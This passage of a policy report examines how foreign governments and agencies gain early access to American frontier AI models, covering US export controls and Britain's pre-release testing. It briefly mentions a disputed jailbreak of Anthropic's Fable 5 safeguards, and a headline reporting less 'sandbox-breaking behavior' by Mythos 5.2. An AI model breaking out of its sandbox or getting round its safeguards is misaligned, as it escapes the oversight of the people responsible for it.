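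Some requests did not lead to access, at least at first. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly called for European access to Mythos. The June list included Germany but named no recipient there, so it is unclear whether the bank got access. Singapore's government told parliament on 5 May that it had no direct access. A minister, Tan Kiat How, warned against assuming that the country would always get early access to frontier models. Singapore is not on the June lists.

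Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA in May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By then the European Commission's AI Office had also talked to the company without getting access to its Mythos model. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks, then wrote to the Commission to offer access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier* presents this as OpenAI positioning itself as an alternative to Anthropic. Competition between developers probably gave the EU more leverage that month than its formal requests did, and a smaller market might be able to use such competition too.

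The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Nasscom, India's software industry association, wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. It also notes that Glasswing at first had no Indian members. It is unclear whether the letter had any effect, but it addressed what Anthropic says it looks for. Canada approached Anthropic more directly. Osman and Hemmadi (2026) reported that Solomon discussed Glasswing with Anthropic's executives on 14 April, and his government had access seven weeks later.

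### What selection by the developer means for a country

Anthropic chose organisations mainly for the software they maintain, which favours countries that are home to widely used software or infrastructure. South Korea, for example, has Samsung and SK Hynix, whose products are in devices around the world. A country of five million people might depend just as heavily on its own tax or hospital system, but an attack on that system could not directly affect 100 million people. Anthropic applied the 100 million figure to most new members, not all, so a small country could still argue for an exception. Its case would be stronger if it could cite a domestic company or open-source project that foreigners also rely on.

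Countries outside a programme still benefit when its members repair shared software. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in its software, its users everywhere get the patch, and open-source maintainers have accepted 458 patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Companies can also repair their own software with weaker models, as Mozilla did and as Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May. These repairs reduce the harm of exclusion. But a programme's members are unlikely to check software that only one country uses, and a government outside the programme still hears about flaws in shared software later than they do.

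Even a government whose companies are members may be among the last to learn what they find. If SK Telecom used Mythos to find a serious flaw in its network, Glasswing's terms would encourage it to share its findings with other members, most of them foreign companies, but would not require it to tell the South Korean government. KISA's own membership lets the agency run the model but does not entitle it to see what SK Telecom found. Governments could fix this without Anthropic's permission by requiring critical companies to report serious flaws to the national cyber agency, or by writing that duty into public contracts. A company might resist for fear of leaks, which is reasonable after what happened with PHP.

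Membership also did not guarantee foreign defenders access to later models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, but an American export-control order soon suspended access to it. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored the model to "a set of US organizations", according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some verified American organisations until October, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. A foreign agency that got Mythos Preview in June could therefore have been two versions behind its American counterparts by the end of the summer.

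### Who can apply for Mythos 5.2

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and began to take applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promised that the programme would cover new models as well as Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which went on general sale that day with filters that block high-risk cyber work. Approved users therefore get this model with fewer restrictions, but no earlier than the public.

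The programme has three tiers. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set no nationality requirement for any of them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
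| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

A ministry's security team can apply for the first tier if it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must also use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys. For the second tier, Anthropic explicitly accepts government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. Applicants must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. They must also carry out background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, election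 interference and the mass destruction of data.

Foreign organisations seem to be gaining access. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Mythos 5.2. The Tech Portal notes that the company did not disclose its tier or what it had run so far. The announcement is therefore fairly weak evidence of how Anthropic treats foreign applicants, and no evidence of how it treats foreign governments. The top tier may be harder for foreign applicants to enter, since the US government takes part in the review. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into that tier, but says that most critical-infrastructure operators need only the first tier.

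Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure. A national cyber agency that wanted to check hospitals or local councils would probably need separate approval for what Anthropic calls external use. Anthropic allows a managed service, in which the agency's staff run the model and hand over only finished results. This would suit many governments, and Anthropic aims to decide such applications in about a week.

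Confidentiality may put some governments off. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, so an American company would hold information about weaknesses in another state's systems. India's securities regulator raised concerns about data confidentiality when it set up a task force on such tools in May. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in infrastructure they control, but this is not yet generally available. American agencies have had separate access since 30 November through Amazon cloud servers that US citizens operate, but foreign governments have no equivalent.

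Businesses and public bodies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They get access through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs. A tax office that only wants its code checked should probably start with this simpler option.

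Mythos 5.2 is better than the alternatives, though not by a huge margin. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, with its safeguards off, and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The same programme can reduce the safeguards on Opus 5.5, so permission for cyber work may matter more to a new applicant than access to the most capable model. Price is less of a barrier than it was in April, because Mythos 5.2 starts at less than a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

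### Anthropic's pause on general release

Early access could soon matter more again. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve, with no fixed end date. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, remain available.

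Many headlines concerned a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, to January. The release pause matters more to a government seeking early access because it affects who can use a model that Anthropic has already built. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes American legislation that would require testing and audits of frontier models. Other governments would have no direct say in that legislation either.

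Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough and that outsiders cannot check the training delay. The first objection also applies to the release pause, because a foreign government cannot shorten or extend it and may not know which models the company is holding back. But Anthropic has shown that it will accept real delays. The post cites Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

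A longer pause keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and gives everyone more time to patch, but it also extends the period when only Anthropic and those it selects can use the model. If Anthropic again supplies a held-back model to chosen defenders, as it did with Mythos Preview, it would probably ask its existing verified users first. A government team that may want such a model should apply before it needs one, especially for Red Team Access, where reviews are already taking longer than planned.

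## How the United States decides who sees American models first

A foreign agency that persuades Anthropic or OpenAI to give it early access may still have to wait for the US government, which has influenced who can use new American models since June 2026. The government has three instruments: voluntary testing agreements, an executive order that offers it a first look at cyber-capable models, and export controls. Only the export controls are legally binding, and the government has used them against just one developer, for 18 days, but this showed that it could cut off every foreign user of a model overnight.

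### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration later turned the testing body, then called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, into CAISI. CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new government's priorities and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft also signed a similar agreement with Britain's AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

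The agreements cover testing both before and after release. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government, gives CAISI regular feedback.

The tests give the government information about a model but no stated power over its release. CAISI lists their purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements, and understanding AI capabilities and the state of international competition. It does not mention foreign governments as testers or as recipients of the results. A country without its own testers therefore has no claim to CAISI's findings, even those relevant to its networks.

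### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump called off a ceremony to sign the order in late May, saying he disliked parts of the text and worried about competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Officials had considered making government approval of new models mandatory, and an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. The version Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary and allows up to 30 days.

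*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, calls for government agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models are above the threshold and therefore "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together, and the partners get the model early.

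The order gives the government its 30 days before the trusted partners get access, although many press reports describe this as a 30-day review before public release. It does not specify how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had four weeks, a ministry outside the scheme would get access almost two months after the US government.

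The order neither mentions foreign governments nor excludes foreign partners, but its stated reasons for choosing partners are promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The examples elsewhere in the order are American: federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A foreign company that American infrastructure depends on, such as a maker of network equipment, might qualify, but it would be much harder to make the case for a foreign hospital.

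The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers, with input from Commerce officials and using a threshold that outsiders cannot see. A country whose own signals-intelligence agency works closely with the NSA may therefore have a better chance of early access than one whose contacts are at CAISI. The order creates no enforceable rights, so an organisation that the government leaves out cannot use it to appeal.

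The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Leading developers met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the resulting framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, so the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", as reported in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

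It is reasonable to keep the benchmark classified, since test questions lose their value when they leak and some may reveal real weaknesses. That does not explain why the rules for choosing partners should be secret. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). American companies that wanted trusted-partner status did not know how to get it (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*), and foreign governments probably knew no more.

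### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It supplied Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to fewer customers. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

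At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration acted after Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak and, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to take them seriously. Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix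 any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Outsiders still cannot tell who was right about the jailbreak, because neither side has published enough detail. Axios could not find out how Anthropic resolved the government's concerns.

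Within the next two weeks, at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics protested the directive in a letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Allied leaders had an unusually good chance to intervene in mid-June, when the G7 summit in France brought together Trump, Anthropic's chief executive and several European leaders. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the directive and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

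On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the Indian government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

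On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the protocols as covering how Anthropic releases its models, so the commitment to cooperate on them matters most to other countries.

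### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export-control law mostly concerns goods, software and technical information that leave a country. But American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This is how a letter about exports could stop Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's own model.

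Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could cover foreign contractors, as well as employees who use the model only through office software that passes their requests to it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the legal grounds. Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce does this in an "is-informed letter", which binds the recipient without a published rule.

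Mayer Brown first questions whether giving customers remote access to Anthropic's Fable 5 counts as an export. Customers send requests to a server and get answers back, but the model stays on the server. The Commerce Department's export bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and there would be little need for it if the bureau already had that power.

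It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify the item. An earlier rule on AI exports, from January 2025, covered a model's weights but not the model itself, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

Finally, the power concerning military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

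Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Members of Congress also raised questions in a letter sent on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick then withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them, so Commerce still claims the power to control remote access. The objections look strong, but they would do little to help a foreign government in the next emergency, because the whole episode lasted 18 days and a court case usually takes much longer.

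### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited a release in June, though no legal order required it to. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5.

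Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The memo is probably more accurate, since it was written for staff, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies.

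OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". Meanwhile, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI released the model the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with officials and called the government's technical abilities impressive.

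CAISI's tests are voluntary and it cannot block a release itself, but this case shows that its results can matter a great deal once the White House decides to wait for them. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to follow CAISI's work.

### What users outside the United States lost

| Period (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected organisations | Not yet released |
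| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1–8 July | The public | A set of US organisations | Approved companies |
| From 9 July | The public | A set of US organisations | The public |

Ordinary customers in the United States and abroad lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The lasting difference between Americans and foreigners was in access to Mythos 5, which American defenders regained first. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, though it is hard to say by how much. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so the foreign organisations that had joined Project Glasswing on 2 June probably kept Mythos Preview, a capable but older model.

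Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated workflow that might use the model, then disable or reroute each one. A government department that had connected Fable 5 to its systems would have had the same work to do, with no warning.

Britain's testers at AISI helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model at the same moment as everyone else. AISI's access gave Britain early knowledge of the model but did not guarantee that anyone in Britain could keep using it.

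Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", and the end of the controls did not fully reassure allies. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking them from the most powerful models and criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own. The State Department told Combs (2026), for *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, that it saw no conflict between the restrictions and Pax Silica, its programme of technology partnerships with allies.

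### Who chooses the trusted partners

The administration then seems to have extended its control from two launches to early access in general. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had made those decisions through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities like the one the June order had called for.

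Other outlets retold the story with different degrees of certainty. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the companies' partner lists now required government approval. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said only that future releases could require such approval. Both relied on CNBC's two sources, so neither independently confirms the story.

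The White House replied that it does not approve private companies' releases and that cooperation is voluntary. This is true of the June order, which lets the government help select partners but does not require developers to participate. The White House's claim is harder to reconcile with events that month, when officials approved the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and, by most accounts, each early customer for GPT-5.6.

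The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a frequent critic of Trump, and its account leaves out some contrary evidence. OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before the launch, well before Lutnick's letter, so fear of export controls cannot explain all its cooperation. But OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. It objected publicly but complied, two weeks after the government shut down its main rival's best models, so it probably did not feel free to refuse.

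Later events also suggest that the US government wants to see new models first. Google gave it early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Foreigners can get some access, but the Indian company Data Ingenious announced its access to Mythos 5.2 only after Fable 5.2 was generally available. American control appears to be tightest in the weeks before a general release, when early access is most valuable.

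### CAISSI and the White House Accord in late 2026

The testing body that allies know best had meanwhile weakened. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was serving as acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

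Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had also become closer to the White House, and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or industry pressure could alter the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more of the money and attention it needs.

The most immediate loss for other countries is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. Any government could use its reports on the safety of particular models without negotiating for access. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Allied institutes that want to work with CAISSI also have to deal with its frequent changes of leadership, and its results may go to the White House first. The Associated Press describes no role for foreign governments in the new arrangement.

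The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, does not give them one either. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The six companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks at each company.

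Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law over time. These commitments would not give an allied government earlier access to a model, but the auditors' reports could be useful to that government if a developer agreed to share them.

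On 4 October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies as the groups the force is supposed to work with, but not foreign governments. A government that wants the next set of American rules to include allied access should probably approach the force's leaders before the report is finished, or ask a developer that sells in its market to raise the matter.

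### What a developer's promise of access is worth

Trump signed the executive order on the same day that Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to more foreign organisations. Ten days later, Anthropic could not legally give its newest models to any of them. The company could not guarantee them the same access as American users, though it had not broken a promise to them.

A developer's promise of early access therefore holds only while the US government allows it. Anthropic's June commitments strengthen this limit, because the company has agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models. If Anthropic breaks that agreement, Commerce can reimpose the controls. If Anthropic broke a promise to a foreign customer, the customer could complain and perhaps switch to another developer, but it could not remove a model from the world market.

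American officials have a serious reason for wanting this power. If a jailbreak did turn a public model into a reliable tool for attacking networks, allies would be among the victims and would want someone to be able to stop it quickly. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Officials who think of models this way are likely to treat foreign access as an exception that allies have to justify, even when the developer wants to sell.

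Better law could make the government's power to restrict models more predictable without removing it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Allies would then know the rules, but they might find a restriction harder to challenge, since the president would have the clear legal authority that lawyers found missing in June.

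Contracts can help a little. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. Anthropic criticised the order it received but obeyed it the same evening. A promise to sue would be useful against a ban that lasted for years, but it would probably not have restored Fable 5 any sooner.

A government negotiating with an American developer should ask whether the US government has to approve the arrangement and whether it has already done so. It should also seek a commitment from Washington, ideally one that names the country's cyber agency as a trusted partner for future models as well as the current one. Even with that commitment, it should use a new model on its most important systems first, because Lutnick's June letter allowed him to change the list of approved users at any time.

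## Britain's voluntary testing agreements with developers

Britain has obtained more access to test American models than any other US ally, although no law obliges developers to cooperate. On 8 July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that no other country outside the United States could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (models whose weights the developer keeps private) before release. He also called this access "very tenuous" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without showing it to British testers.

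### How AISI obtained access

The arrangement predates AISI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. Sunak raised the risks of AI and invited them to a safety summit in Britain that November. They agreed to let a group of government experts test their newest models early, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian-language account of the institute's origins. No government had made such a deal before. All three men had publicly compared AI's dangers to those of pandemics and nuclear war, so refusing a safety test would have been awkward.

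Sunak turned the group into an institute at the time of the summit. An early document published by the UK Parliament states that the institute "is not a regulator". This probably made developers more willing to cooperate, since they could show it a dangerous model without risking a fine or a ban.

Some developers still refused access. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, despite the agreement at the summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name the companies responsible. The government could do little else, because nobody had broken a law.

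Access improved as the institute became more useful to developers. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, several of them before release. It offered companies skilled testers who could consult the intelligence services and who tried to break the companies' safeguards. For example, they attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week. But ПульсХаб noted that the institute rarely published results or revealed whether companies had acted on them, so at that stage outsiders had little evidence that the tests made models safer.

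In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. AISI would no longer study bias, which had been part of its original remit. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, saw the change as a move towards American policy. The Trump administration's later restrictions still affected AISI.

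### Budget and staff

AISI started with £100 million of public money, about ten times as much as its American counterpart. In October 2025, the government allocated it £240 million for the spending period ending in 2029/30, according to The Independent's *Government confirms £55bn boost for science and tech research and development*. That is £60 million a year over four years, which fits the Associated Press estimate that AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget.

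On 24 October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million (about $160 million) for AISI, half as much again as the 2025 allocation. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, mistakenly gives this figure in euros. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* gives it in pounds, and Reid's conversion of 100 million into $134 million matches the exchange rate for sterling. Neither report says how many years the money covers, so AISI's new annual budget is unclear.

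AISI may receive more funding. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not give AISI's share, and some of the £500 million may be the money announced in October.

The government has been less exact about staff numbers. In February 2025, the technology secretary at the time called AISI's staff the largest team in any government working on AI capabilities and risks (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Comparing budgets probably overstates the difference, because CAISI can borrow specialists from across the American government.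 Despite its larger budget, AISI did not receive equal treatment in September 2026.

### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

AISI had a good 2026 until September. Its tests of Mythos Preview in April attracted a lot of interest, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI then tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release on 9 June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords a week later that only a handful of organisations had been given this access.

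The access had limits even then. At the July hearing, committee member Charlie Maynard pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked. He added that AISI had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan replied that AISI had carried out a "pretty full set" of evaluations and offered to send the committee details.

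Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved members of Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model but AISI had not, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, but said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

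AISI could still use the underlying model, because the public could use Fable 5.1 from the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. British testers therefore lost early access to the model and access to the version with fewer restrictions on cyber and biological work.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release a week earlier (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). When the Liberal Democrat leader raised the matter in Parliament on 9 September, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied only that AI brought both risks and solutions for national security (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

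AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. According to Mint, he also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". At that point, the exclusion could still have been one company's decision about one model.

### The American request to test first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. An unnamed official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK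 AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

The policy may explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, or perhaps the White House had applied its policy less strictly than the official claimed. Either way, the request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban on British tests, although some later reports made it sound like one.

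Testing a model second can still matter a great deal when a developer allows only days for it. If American testers use all the time before a release, British testers get the model only when the public does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats all three as models that AISI would not get to test, though neither company confirmed this.

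The timing was embarrassing for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that AISI should have a leading role in global AI safety. He met Trump on the day the three models came out. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

### Why Washington reversed

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI models before release. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access.

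Only the British side has given reasons for the change. In his speech, Narayan credited talks with the US government and developers at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. These accounts are plausible, but they mostly come from people who would like to take credit for the result. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

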